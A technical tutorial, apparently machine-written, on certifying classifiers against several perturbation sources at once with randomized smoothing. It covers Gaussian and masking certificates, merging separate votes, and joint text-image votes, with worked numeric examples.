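# Certifying a classifier against several kinds of perturbation at once with stacked randomized smoothing

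## How a smoothing certificate works, and what a second perturbation source changes

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably stable under small changes to its input. Neural networks lack this stability by default, and an attacker can usually make one misclassify an image with changes too small for a person to notice. Many defences worked only until someone designed a better attack. A robustness certificate avoids this problem by proving, for one particular input, that no change below a stated size can alter the classifier's answer.

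Smoothing bases its proof on a vote. An ordinary model, the *base classifier*, assigns a class to each of many copies of the input, each with fresh random noise. The *smoothed classifier* returns the most common class. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change only a few votes and cannot overturn a large enough majority. Any model can serve as the base classifier because the proof uses only its outputs.

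A certificate of this kind normally covers one *perturbation source*, meaning one channel through which an adversary can change the model's inputs or training data, with its own measure of size. Sources include pixel changes in an image, edited words, rotations (measured by angle) and altered training examples (measured by number). The *budget* for a source is the largest perturbation from it that the guarantee allows. An adversary can use more than one source, as anyone who posts a picture with a caption controls both. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a guarantee about pixel distances is unlikely to cover a rotated or shifted image. A single guarantee across two or more sources builds on the certificate for one.

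### The Gaussian certificate

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the certificate for Gaussian noise that later constructions start from. The clean input is x, the adversary's change is δ, and r is the length of δ in the Euclidean norm (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes). The noise is normal and independent for each pixel, with standard deviation σ. The top class is A, and p is the probability that the base classifier returns A on a noisy copy of x. The proof must establish how far the adversary can lower that probability by moving the input to x + δ.

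Since p is the only known fact about the base classifier, the answer has to hold for every base classifier with the same p, including the least favourable one. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about the best way to tell two distributions apart, identifies that classifier. Noisy copies of x form a round cloud centred on x, and noisy copies of x + δ form an identical cloud centred on x + δ. At any point z, the density of the attacked cloud divided by the density of the clean one is

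L(z) = exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − r²/(2σ²) ).

This likelihood ratio grows as z moves in the direction of δ. Let S be the set of points where L(z) is at most a threshold t, with t chosen so that S contains exactly a share p of the clean cloud. By the lemma, no base classifier with top-class probability p is less likely to return A under attack than the one that returns A on S and another class everywhere else.

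This follows from comparing S with any other region for class A that also contains at least a share p of the clean cloud. The other region leaves out some points in S and adds some points outside it. Under the clean cloud, the added points have at least as much weight as the omitted ones. Under the attacked cloud, the weight of the added points is more than t times its clean value, while the weight of the omitted points is at most t times its clean value. The other region therefore contains at least as much of the attacked cloud as S does.

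It remains to measure S. Because L depends on z only through δ·(z − x), the set S is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For a clean copy, δ·(z − x) is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σr, so the boundary lies at σr·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For an attacked copy the same quantity has mean r² and the same standard deviation. The share of attacked copies that land in S is therefore

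Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This formula is the first example of a *worst-case map*: a function that takes the top class's probability and a budget, and returns the lowest probability an adversary could leave. If that value stays above one half, A still wins. Solving for r gives the *certified radius*, the budget proved safe for one source at one input:

r < σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Suppose p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5. Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and the certified radius is about 1.16. The worst-case map drops from 0.99 at r = 0 to about 0.91 at r = 0.5 and about 0.63 at r = 1, then crosses one half at the certified radius. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1 could change a single pixel by its whole range or a thousand pixels by 8 of their 255 levels each.

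An upper bound on the runner-up's probability gives a slightly larger radius, which is σ/2 times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the top probability and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's. Cohen and colleagues found that in practice most of the votes that don't go to A go to one other class, so setting the runner-up's probability to 1 − p reduces the radius only slightly and yields the simpler formula.

That formula gives the largest radius that can be certified from p alone. For any longer perturbation, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier with the same p whose vote changes. For a particular base classifier, the smoothed version may still be far more robust than the certificate guarantees. They also construct a base classifier whose smoothed version returns the same class everywhere, although the formula certifies only an arbitrarily small radius.

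Increasing σ gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes inputs harder for the base classifier to classify, which lowers p. Performance is usually measured by *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certificate at a stated budget. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues report 57% plain accuracy at σ = 0.5 and 37% certified accuracy at radius 1. At σ = 1, plain accuracy drops to 44%, but certified accuracy is still 12% at radius 3.

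In this measure, correctness comes from the test labels, not the certificate. Cullen and colleagues stress that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different class, whether or not the current class is correct. Their example is a useless classifier that returns the same class with an expectation of 0.75 for every input, and so certifies every input. An input that an adversary has already altered can also be certified.

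### Estimating p from a finite number of votes

For a neural network, p has no formula, so the certificate relies on an estimate from samples. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues guesses the top class from 100 noisy copies of the input, then uses a separate batch of 100,000 to compute a lower bound on that class's probability. The batches must be separate because a class chosen for its high count in one batch tends to be overrepresented in that batch. If the lower bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. Otherwise, it uses the bound in place of p in the radius formula.

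The lower bound is usually the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound. Suppose k of n votes went to class A. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, defines the bound as the smallest probability of a vote for A at which the chance of getting k or more votes exceeds α. Smaller probabilities are ruled out because they make such a high count too unlikely. With α = 0.001, a count of 99,000 out of 100,000 gives a lower bound of about 0.989. At σ = 0.5, the radius is then 1.145, compared with 1.163 if p were known to be exactly 0.99. With 990 votes out of 1,000, the bound falls to about 0.976 and the radius to about 0.99.

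The *failure probability* α is the chance that sampling error makes a certificate wrong. Voráček notes that it corresponds to one event, overestimating p. It describes the procedure over many runs, not any one finished certificate. Someone who certifies 10,000 test inputs at α = 0.001 should expect up to ten certificates to rely on an overestimate of p.

Sampling also limits the radius. If all n votes agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n), which is about 0.99993 for 100,000 votes and α = 0.001. The radius therefore cannot exceed 3.81σ, or 1.91 at σ = 0.5. This is why the certified accuracy that Cohen and colleagues report at σ = 0.5 falls from 29% at radius 1.5 to zero at radius 2. Ten times as many votes would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ.

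Part of this loss comes from the bound rather than the data. For any true p above α^(1/n), the Clopper-Pearson bound can never exceed p, so the chance of error there is zero rather than α. Voráček fixes this with a randomized version that draws one extra random number and errs with probability exactly α. He also replaces the fixed sample size with confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold simultaneously after every vote, so sampling can stop as soon as the answer is clear. An input that plainly cannot reach the target radius may need only ten votes, but the fixed procedure uses 100,000. If 100,000 votes are too few, the fixed procedure cannot simply draw more and test again, because it has already used up its allowed error probability α.

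The amount of computation matters more when there are several perturbation sources. In 2019, one ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds to compute. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) use 2,000 passes through the model per image as their reference for smoothing, and call even that prohibitive for many uses.

A guarantee that depends on more than one estimated probability has to divide α among the estimates. The standard tool is the union bound, by which the probability that at least one estimate fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) is a typical case. It uses 3M bounds, each with failure probability β/(3M), so that all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − β. Dividing α among a few estimates reduces the certified radius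 only slightly. For example, halving α from 0.001 to 0.0005 lowers the ceiling on the Gaussian radius from 3.81σ to 3.79σ. The larger burden is the computation needed to collect a second set of votes.

### Noise that hides parts of the input

Gaussian noise suits small changes spread over many pixels. It isn't meaningful for words, and it works poorly against an adversary who makes large changes to a few pixels. The usual noise for those cases hides random parts of the input. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, keep k randomly chosen pixels out of d and replace the rest with a symbol meaning "no information", which is distinct from black. The budget is now the number ρ of pixels that the adversary may change arbitrarily.

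The worst-case map follows from a comparison of the clean and the altered image under the same random choice of visible pixels. If none of the altered pixels is visible, the two masked images are identical and the base classifier's answer is the same for both. Votes can change only in the remaining cases. Writing Δ for the chance that at least one altered pixel stays visible, the top class's probability falls at most from p to

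p − Δ, where Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k)/C(d, k),

and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The certificate holds if p − Δ is above one half.

On MNIST's 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi keep 45 pixels visible and certify the median test image against 8 altered pixels. For 8 pixels Δ is about 0.38, so the top class needs more than 88% of the vote. An image with p = 0.99 keeps at least 0.61 of the vote at 8 altered pixels and 0.51 at 11, and loses its certificate at 12. Even a unanimous vote could not certify 12 altered pixels, because Δ is then 0.51. Under hiding noise the budget therefore has a fixed ceiling, which only hiding more of the input can raise, whereas under Gaussian noise the radius grows without limit as p approaches 1. This difference affects any attempt to combine the two maps.

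Some schemes hide each part independently instead of keeping a fixed number. If h is the chance of hiding any one part and the adversary alters m of them, then Δ = 1 − h^m. For example, if each word of a text is hidden with probability 0.9 and three words are edited, then Δ = 0.271. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) derives the same subtraction from the Neyman-Pearson lemma. A masked copy that shows the original version of an altered part can come from the clean input but never from the altered one. The worst-case classifier therefore votes for A on as many of these copies as it can, and losing those votes after the attack leaves only p − Δ.

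Other discrete noise, such as random word substitutions, may have no short formula, but the method is the same. It groups the possible noisy copies by likelihood ratio, then fills the groups with votes for A, starting with those most likely under the clean input relative to the altered one, until their total probability under the clean input reaches p. The map's output is the probability of the filled groups under the altered input.

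All of these maps depend on the model and the input only through p. Scholten and colleagues define the map as a minimum over all classifiers with the same p, and Zargarbashi and colleagues write such bounds as functions of only p and the set of allowed perturbations. The output rises with p and falls as the budget grows. It is also a probability, so in principle another map can use it as its p.

### What changes with a second source

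A safety filter that reads an image together with a text has to flag harmful combinations. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where the image and the text are each harmless alone but harmful together. A developer could certify the filter against pixel changes with the text held fixed, then against text edits with the image held fixed. Each certificate would be correct, but an adversary who changes both inputs could still get past the filter. The text certificate starts from the value of p at the clean image, and that value no longer applies once the image has changed.

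Suppose a classifier takes two camera views as input, every vote has Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 on both, and p = 0.99. If an adversary changes only one view, the certified radius is 1.16. If the adversary changes both by 1.0, the combined change has length √2, about 1.41, and the worst-case map gives Φ(2.33 − 2.83), or about 0.31. The top class may well lose, even though each change is inside the radius for its own view. With equal budgets, the guarantee reaches only 0.82 per view. The *certified region*, meaning the set of budget combinations proved safe together, is a quarter-disc of radius 1.16 rather than a square with sides of 1.16.

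Delattre and colleagues prove the general point with the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The least favourable classifier for the pair compares the product of the two likelihood ratios with a single threshold, so a noisy copy can count as suspicious when its text and image each look only slightly suspicious. In general, no pair of separate thresholds, one per input, reproduces this rule.

Three things about the adversary and the desired guarantee decide which construction applies, and it pays to settle them before drawing a single sample.

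In an either-or threat, the adversary perturbs only one source, within that source's budget. In a simultaneous threat, the adversary may use both budgets on the same input. With budgets of 1.16 per view, the camera example is safe against the either-or threat but unsafe against the simultaneous one. An either-or guarantee is useful when it is unclear how to measure a single change. For example, Nandi, Addepalli and Rangwani (2023), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, want one classifier with certificates for both the ℓ1 norm, which sums the absolute pixel changes, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length used above. Where one person controls two channels, such as a picture and its caption, only a simultaneous guarantee is worth having. A simultaneous guarantee implies the either-or guarantee at the same budgets, but not vice versa.

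**Separate inputs or the same input.** An image and its caption are separate inputs. The adversary can edit them in either order and the same pair reaches the model, and independent noise added to one does not change the other. A rotation followed by pixel noise acts twice on one image. The order can matter there, because noise added before a rotation is rotated along with the image. Training labels and a test image can also be treated as separate inputs. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) observes that smoothing works for any function with a yes-or-no output, not just a trained classifier. It takes the function to be the whole process of training on a data set and then classifying a test point, so the training labels and the test image are both inputs to that function.

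The Gaussian certificate covers the ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies, but a deployed system takes a finite vote and abstains when the result is too close. Cohen and colleagues warn that an adversary can cause abstentions without leaving the certified radius, by pushing the top class's probability down to just over one half, where a finite vote often abstains. A threshold of one half is still fine if abstaining is harmless, for example because a person then reviews the case. If the system needs to give the same answer without abstaining, the certificate should require the probability to stay above a higher threshold τ, which shortens the radius to σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). For p = 0.99, σ = 0.5 and τ = 0.6, the radius is 1.04 instead of 1.16, and a vote of 1,000 copies almost always returns the top class when the split is 60–40.

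Allowing abstention also affects which input the certificate is for. In the setting of Zargarbashi and colleagues, the defender computes the certificate for whatever input arrives, altered or not, and uses the prediction only if the certificate holds. The certified set around the received input must then include the clean one. This makes no difference for pixel distances, but if the adversary may insert words into a text, the defender has to certify against deleting them.

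### Four constructions and one name

The literature offers four ways to build the combined guarantee.

- Someone who faces an either-or threat can hold separate votes, one under each kind of noise, and merge the resulting certificates, as Nandi and colleagues do for the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms.
- In a *joint vote*, a single majority vote, every sample carries the noise for all sources at once. Delattre and colleagues derive the exact worst-case map for such a vote when one source is discrete and the other Gaussian.
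- Worst-case maps can also act one after the other, with the probability that survives the first source's budget going into the map for the second.
- A *nested vote* is an outer vote over noise for one source in which each ballot is the result of an inner vote over noise for another. An inner result that comes from sampling is sometimes wrong, and *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) allows for that by subtracting the inner error probability from p before computing the outer radius.

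No standard name covers all four. Delattre and colleagues call their joint vote "hybrid". Scholten and colleagues use "hierarchical" for smoothing that selects pixels at random and adds noise only to those. Their adversary makes a single perturbation, limited in both the number of pixels it changes and its total size. "Stacked" has no fixed meaning in this literature. Here, *stacked smoothing* means any construction that smooths against two or more perturbation sources and gives one guarantee for all of them, whether the noise goes into one vote or several.

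## One perturbation or the other: merging certificates from separate votes

When an attacker can use one kind of perturbation or the other, a defender can merge the certificates from separate votes. Nandi and colleagues do this for two measures of a change to the same image, the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) and the ℓ2 norm (the Euclidean length).

The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the same perturbation can differ greatly. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 pixel values. Changing one value by 0.5 gives a length of 0.5 in both norms. Changing every value by 0.009 gives an ℓ2 length of about 0.5 but an ℓ1 length of about 28.

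### What each vote certifies

A Gaussian ℓ2 radius is also an ℓ1 radius of the same size. The squared ℓ1 norm equals the sum of the squared changes plus cross terms that are never negative, so no change is longer in ℓ2 than in ℓ1. Every change with ℓ1 length below r therefore lies inside the ℓ2 ball of radius r. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) shows that p alone cannot give a larger ℓ1 radius under Gaussian noise. This is because Gaussian noise gives equal protection in every direction, including that of a change to a single pixel value, which has the same length in both norms.

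Uniform noise is the better choice for ℓ1. It adds to each pixel value an independent number drawn evenly between −λ and λ, so the noisy copies fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. An attack shifts the cube, and the share of the old cube that lies outside the new one is at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), where ‖δ‖₁ is the ℓ1 length of the change. The worst-case map is therefore p − ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), and the ℓ1 radius is

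2λ(p − ½).

This radius can never exceed λ. Under Gaussian noise, the slope limit applies to a different quantity, Φ⁻¹(p), which has no upper bound. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes the Gaussian certificate as a proof that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 length. With a standard deviation of 0.5 for both kinds of noise, p = 0.8 gives an ℓ1 radius of 0.52 under uniform noise and 0.42 under Gaussian noise. At p = 0.99, the Gaussian radius is larger, at 1.16 compared with 0.85 under uniform noise.

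Comparing the two at equal noise is misleading, though, because uniform noise reduces accuracy less. Nandi and colleagues compare them by *average certified radius*, the mean radius over the test images, with misclassified images counted as zero. At a standard deviation of 0.25, Gaussian smoothing has a larger ℓ1 average than uniform smoothing (0.430 against 0.331) but lower clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images (76.4% against 86.4%). Raising the uniform noise to a standard deviation of 1 lowers its clean accuracy to 75.2% and raises its ℓ1 average to 0.967, more than twice the Gaussian average.

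The uniform vote certifies only a tiny ℓ2 radius. For an image with d pixel values, an ℓ1 length can be up to √d times the ℓ2 length, about 55 times for CIFAR-10, so an ℓ1 radius of 0.276 converts to an ℓ2 radius of 0.005. A better proof would not make this radius useful, since *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that no ℓ2 radius valid for all classifiers can reach 2λ/√d under this noise.

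### The merging rules

Nandi and colleagues query one base classifier under both kinds of noise and take a separate vote for each. Each vote either abstains or returns a class with an ℓ1 and an ℓ2 radius, and four rules combine the two outcomes into one result.

| The two votes | Merged output | Merged radii |
|---|---|---|
| Same class | That class | The larger radius in each norm |
| Only one abstains | The other vote's class | The other vote's radii |
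| Both abstain | Abstain | 0 |
| Different classes | Abstain | 0 |

On CIFAR-10, a Gaussian vote with standard deviation 0.60 had an average radius of 0.742 in both ℓ1 and ℓ2 and a clean accuracy of 59.30%. Adding a uniform vote with standard deviation 0.65 raised the ℓ1 average to 0.783 and clean accuracy to 60.26%, but left the ℓ2 average at 0.742. The uniform vote certifies too little in ℓ2 to change that average much. The gain in accuracy must come from inputs on which the Gaussian vote abstains and the uniform vote is correct.

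Merging added a modest 0.041 to the average radius, in one norm, and most of the method's improvement comes from training. The base classifier learned from images with both Gaussian and uniform noise added, with a penalty whenever its outputs under the combined noise differed from its outputs under either noise alone. Before merging, that penalty raised the Gaussian vote's average radius from 0.570 to 0.742 and lowered clean accuracy by about 2.5 points.

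Merging can make results worse if the base classifier isn't suitably trained. Nandi and colleagues also tested a base classifier trained only on uniform noise with standard deviation 0.25, using 500 test images. The uniform vote alone had 86.4% clean accuracy and an ℓ1 average of 0.331, while the Gaussian vote had only 44.6% accuracy. Merging the two gave 58.8% accuracy and an ℓ1 average of 0.279, because every disagreement became an abstention.

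If only ℓ1 perturbations matter, uniform smoothing is a better choice than the merged classifier. At 74.5% clean accuracy, the merged classifier has an ℓ1 average of 0.577, compared with 0.967 for uniform smoothing at similar accuracy.

### Same output, or no different label?

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, warn that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type of perturbation, may be robust to neither. This warning applies to the first merging rule because it takes the larger radius even though only one of the votes is certified that far.

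If both votes return class A with p = 0.85 on an input, using the noise levels above, the Gaussian vote certifies a radius of 0.62 in both ℓ1 and ℓ2. The uniform vote, with λ = 1.126, certifies an ℓ1 radius of 0.79. The merged certificate therefore has a radius of 0.79 in ℓ1 and 0.62 in ℓ2.

Suppose the adversary changes one pixel value by 0.70, which is within the ℓ1 budget. Under uniform noise, A keeps at least 0.54 of the vote. Under Gaussian noise, the worst case is 0.45, so that vote may switch to class B. Both worst cases can occur for the same base classifier because around 190 of the 3,072 values in a typical Gaussian copy lie outside the range of the uniform noise, so the classifier can treat the two kinds of copy quite differently. If the two votes disagree, the rules return an abstention, which changes the output without giving the adversary a wrong label.

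So for ideal votes, taken over infinitely many copies, the larger radius guarantees only that the output won't change to a different label. Guaranteeing the same output requires the smaller radius. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a voting rule, with proof, that leads to the same conclusion. The rule certifies an ensemble only if the certified votes for the winning class outnumber all uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any rival class. With two votes of equal weight, both have to be certified.

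On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 average is 0.742 both before and after merging, but merging weakens the guarantee. Before merging, the classifier's ideal output stays the same within the radius, whereas afterwards an ℓ2 change of a few hundredths can be enough to flip the uniform vote and cause an abstention. Adding the second vote therefore makes the certificate worse for a user who needs the same output every time.

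Estimating the votes from a finite number of copies weakens the guarantee further. Suppose the adversary in the example changes the pixel value by 0.78, which is within the certified radius of 0.79. In the worst case, A now has 50.4% of the uniform vote. With 100,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.001, a class needs about 50.5% to avoid an abstention, so the uniform vote will usually abstain. The Gaussian vote can give B as much as 60%, in which case the second rule applies and the merged classifier returns B, even though the change is within the certified radius.

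Mangal and colleagues found the same kind of fault, on a much larger scale, in *cascades*, which try several classifiers in a fixed order and return the answer of the first one that can be certified. Each certificate is correct by itself, but an adversary can move the input to a point where a different classifier answers. One cascade for handwritten digits was supposedly certified and correct on 96% of test images. Their attack changed the label within the certified distance for 89% of those, which left 11% accuracy. The merging rules are much safer because they abstain when two confident votes conflict. In the example, the fault can occur only at ℓ1 lengths between about 0.777 and 0.788, although with only 1,000 copies per vote the range would begin near 0.68.

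Under a stricter second rule, the merged classifier abstains unless both votes return the same class. This removes the fault, because the merged classifier can then return B only if both votes do, and the vote still certified for A would return B only through sampling error. However, the merged classifier now abstains whenever either vote abstains, so it loses the extra accuracy that the original rule gained.

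A guarantee that permits abstention is acceptable if it is stated as such. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) certify that a network either classifies each altered input correctly or assigns it to an "abstain" class. *Robust Privacy* (2026) points out that leaving abstentions out of the results overstates the certified guarantee. A merged certificate should come with two radii per norm, one that permits abstention and one that does not.

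### Changes that mix the two norms

The merged certificate covers the union of an ℓ1 ball and an ℓ2 ball, but not sums of a perturbation from each. In the example, suppose the adversary changes one pixel value by 0.70 and also spreads a change of ℓ2 length 0.60 evenly over the whole image. Each change is within its own ball, but their sum has an ℓ1 length of about 34 and an ℓ2 length of about 0.93, so it is outside both.

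Even a mixture that splits one budget between its two parts can fall outside both balls. Tramèr and Boneh define an adversary who uses a fraction β of one budget and 1 − β of the other. With 90% of the ℓ1 budget on one pixel value and 10% of the ℓ2 budget spread evenly, the change has an ℓ1 length of about 4.2 and an ℓ2 length of about 0.71, again outside both. This would not matter for a linear classifier. Croce and Hein (2019) explain in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* that its decision boundary is flat, so if both balls lie on one side, every mixture of points from them does too. A smoothed neural network does not generally have this property.

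Tramèr and Boneh found that their CIFAR-10 networks resisted mixtures of pixel changes about as well as they resisted the separate attacks, but that mixing pixel changes with rotations produced a stronger attack. The first result is encouraging evidence about particular networks, though it cannot support a certificate.

The Gaussian vote alone is enough to cover sums of ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations. The ℓ2 length of a sum is at most the sum of the ℓ2 lengths, so a Gaussian radius of 0.62 covers any ℓ1 and ℓ2 parts whose budgets total less than 0.62. Perturbations without a common measure, such as changes to words and pixels, need a construction designed for simultaneous budgets, like the joint vote of Delattre and colleagues.

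### The cost of a second vote

The sample counts add, so two votes of 100,000 copies each take 200,000 passes through the base classifier for each image. By the union bound, the combined failure probability is at most the sum of the separate ones, so two votes at α = 0.001 give a combined bound of 0.002. A defender can also divide a fixed total failure probability unequally between the votes. For example, *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives a third of the total to each of two bounds and divides the last third among all the rival classes.

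Most of this extra work is avoidable. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) replaces uniform noise with a random split of each pixel's range, and gives the classifier only the midpoint of the part that contains the pixel's value. A change to the pixel matters only if the split falls between the old value and the new one, which again limits the loss of probability to ‖δ‖₁/(2λ). Unlike the cube argument, this one does not need the splits to be independent, so a single random number can set all of them. Image values come in 256 levels, so that number has few possible settings and the defender can try them all.

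The resulting vote is exact, so it has no failure probability of its own. On CIFAR-10 it certified 36% of images at ℓ1 radius 4, compared with 27% for uniform noise, and at the largest noise level it took 0.41 seconds per image instead of 13.44. At the noise level in the example, it would need about 570 passes instead of 100,000. It would also never abstain because of sampling error within its own radius, which removes the fault in the second merging rule whenever the ℓ1 vote has the larger radius. The base classifier would have to be trained on both split images and Gaussian noise, and the uniform-only experiment shows the effect of handling one of them badly.

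### Other routes to several norms

A single vote can also give a radius in each norm, and this approach predates separate votes. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses one Gaussian vote to estimate both the smoothed probability and its gradient. Fewer base classifiers are consistent with both estimates than with the probability alone, so the worst case is less severe. The ℓ2 radius is never smaller than the usual one, and the method also gives separate radii for ℓ1 and for ℓ∞, the largest change to any single value. All three radii apply to the same smoothed classifier, so there are no separate votes that could disagree.

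Later work has also certified against several perturbations without smoothing. In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) train a network so that deterministic bounds on its outputs hold for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes. They dismiss the 2023 merging method as too computationally demanding for practical use. They measure *union certified accuracy*, the share of test images classified correctly and certified against all three types of change. With CIFAR-10 budgets of 1.0 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞, their best network reached 29.3%, compared with 3.5% for a network trained only for ℓ∞ and zero for one trained only for ℓ2. Its clean accuracy was only 40.2%. Nandi and colleagues report average radii and leave out ℓ∞, so the two sets of results do not show which method is stronger in ℓ1 and ℓ2. The deterministic guarantee has no failure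 probability and ensures that the network returns the same label, whereas the smoothing guarantee ensures only that the classifier does not return a different one.

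## One vote with noise for every source

Unlike the merged certificates of the previous section, a joint vote covers an adversary who perturbs two sources at once, because every copy that the base classifier labels carries noise for all sources. For an image with a caption, each copy is a noisy image paired with an independently drawn noisy caption. The defender counts the votes and bounds p, the probability of the top class A, as for one source. The worst-case map then takes p and one budget per source, and the certified region contains every combination of budgets for which the map's output stays above the decision threshold.

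All these combinations depend on the same p, so the whole region can fail only if p is overestimated. A defender can therefore test thousands of budget combinations without a union bound, and can choose which ones to report after seeing the votes. The number of passes through the base classifier doesn't have to grow with the number of sources either. However, p is usually lower than with one kind of noise, because the base classifier has to recognise the input under all the noise at once. The sources could also be the training data and the test input, but each noisy copy would then require training a new model.

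### Two Gaussian sources

Suppose a classifier reads a video frame and a sound clip. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the frame and σ₂ to the sound, and the adversary changes them by Euclidean lengths r₁ and r₂. Dividing each input by its own standard deviation turns all the noise into standard normal noise. In the new units the two changes have lengths r₁/σ₁ and r₂/σ₂, and since they affect different coordinates, their combined length follows from Pythagoras. The Gaussian worst-case map therefore becomes

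Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − √((r₁/σ₁)² + (r₂/σ₂)²)),

and for a threshold of one half, the certified region is the inside of an ellipse:

(r₁/σ₁)² + (r₂/σ₂)² < Φ⁻¹(p)².

With p = 0.99, σ₁ = 0.5 and σ₂ = 0.1, the ellipse has a radius of 1.16 for the frame and 0.23 for the sound. It also covers fairly large mixed attacks. An attack that uses half of the frame radius can still use up to 87% of the sound radius before it leaves the ellipse, and one that uses 90% of the frame radius can use up to 44%.

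As in the earlier camera example, the two full radii don't hold at the same time. If p = 0.99 and the adversary uses both in full, the combined length is √2 times 2.33, or 3.29, and the top class may keep only Φ(2.33 − 3.29), about 0.17 of the vote. Because the Gaussian map is exact, some base classifier with p = 0.99 does drop that low. The mistake gets worse as the vote becomes more confident, because each separate radius grows with p and so does the distance by which the pair overshoots the ellipse. The same calculation gives 0.30 at p = 0.9 and 0.10 at p = 0.999. For k Gaussian sources, dividing every separate radius by √k is safe, and leaves 71% of each radius for two sources and half for four.

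The ellipse is a special case of the region certified by Gaussian noise with a different spread in each direction. *ANCER* (2021) chooses those spreads separately for each input to maximise the volume of the certified region, and *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) describes the resulting region as an ellipsoid. Volume is a reasonable target when all directions are pixel values, but it is less meaningful across sources with different units, where the defender has to decide how much audio robustness a unit of image robustness is worth.

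### An exact map for text and images

No rescaling turns edited words into a Euclidean length, so a vote over text and images needs its own worst-case map. Delattre and colleagues derive one from the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Let w be a noisy text, q(w) its probability when the clean text is the starting point, and q′(w) its probability when the altered text is. The text's likelihood ratio is g(w) = q′(w)/q(w). Because the noise on the text and the noise on the image are independent, the ratio for a noisy pair is the product of the two separate ratios:

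g(w) · exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − r²/(2σ²) ),

where x is the clean image, z the noisy one, δ the adversary's change to it and r the length of δ.

The least favourable base classifier returns A exactly where this product is at most some threshold t, so it applies a stricter image cut-off to texts with a higher likelihood ratio. Suppose text noise has only two outcomes, a and b, where b has probability 0.01 for the clean text and 0.5 for the altered one. The ratio is 50 for b and about 0.5 for a, so the classifier returns A for an image paired with b only if the image's ratio is about a hundred times lower than it would need to be with a. Two separate thresholds, one for text and one for images, cannot describe this classifier because they would apply the same image cut-off to every text they accept. Delattre and colleagues use this counterexample to show that separate certificates do not compose.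 They set the ratio of a to exactly 1, which is slightly off because the ratios have to average 1 under the clean distribution, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

To find t, take logarithms. For a given text w, the product is at most t when the image noise in the direction of δ is at most c(w) standard deviations, where

c(w) = r/(2σ) + (σ/r)·(ln t − ln g(w)).

The worst-case classifier must return A with total probability p on clean copies, which gives one equation in the one unknown t:

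F(t) = Σ q(w)·Φ(c(w)) = p.

Altered images shift the noise by r/σ standard deviations towards the cut-off, and altered texts replace q with q′. The top class's worst-case probability is therefore

V = Σ q′(w)·Φ(c(w) − r/σ).

Delattre and colleagues also prove that V never rises as r grows, so checking the full image budget also covers every smaller image change.

For noise that hides words, the sums can be done by hand. Suppose the noise hides each word with probability h and the adversary edits m words. As with single-source hiding noise, the worst-case classifier first returns A on the share Δ = 1 − hᵐ of clean copies that reveal an edited word, and the attack removes all of those votes. The remaining copies have a text ratio of 1 and only the image matters. Solving F(t) = p and substituting into V gives

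(1 − Δ)·Φ( Φ⁻¹((p − Δ)/(1 − Δ)) − r/σ ).

With p = 0.99, h = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and a threshold of one half, this formula gives the following region.

| Edited words | Certified image radius |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.26 |
| 7 | none |

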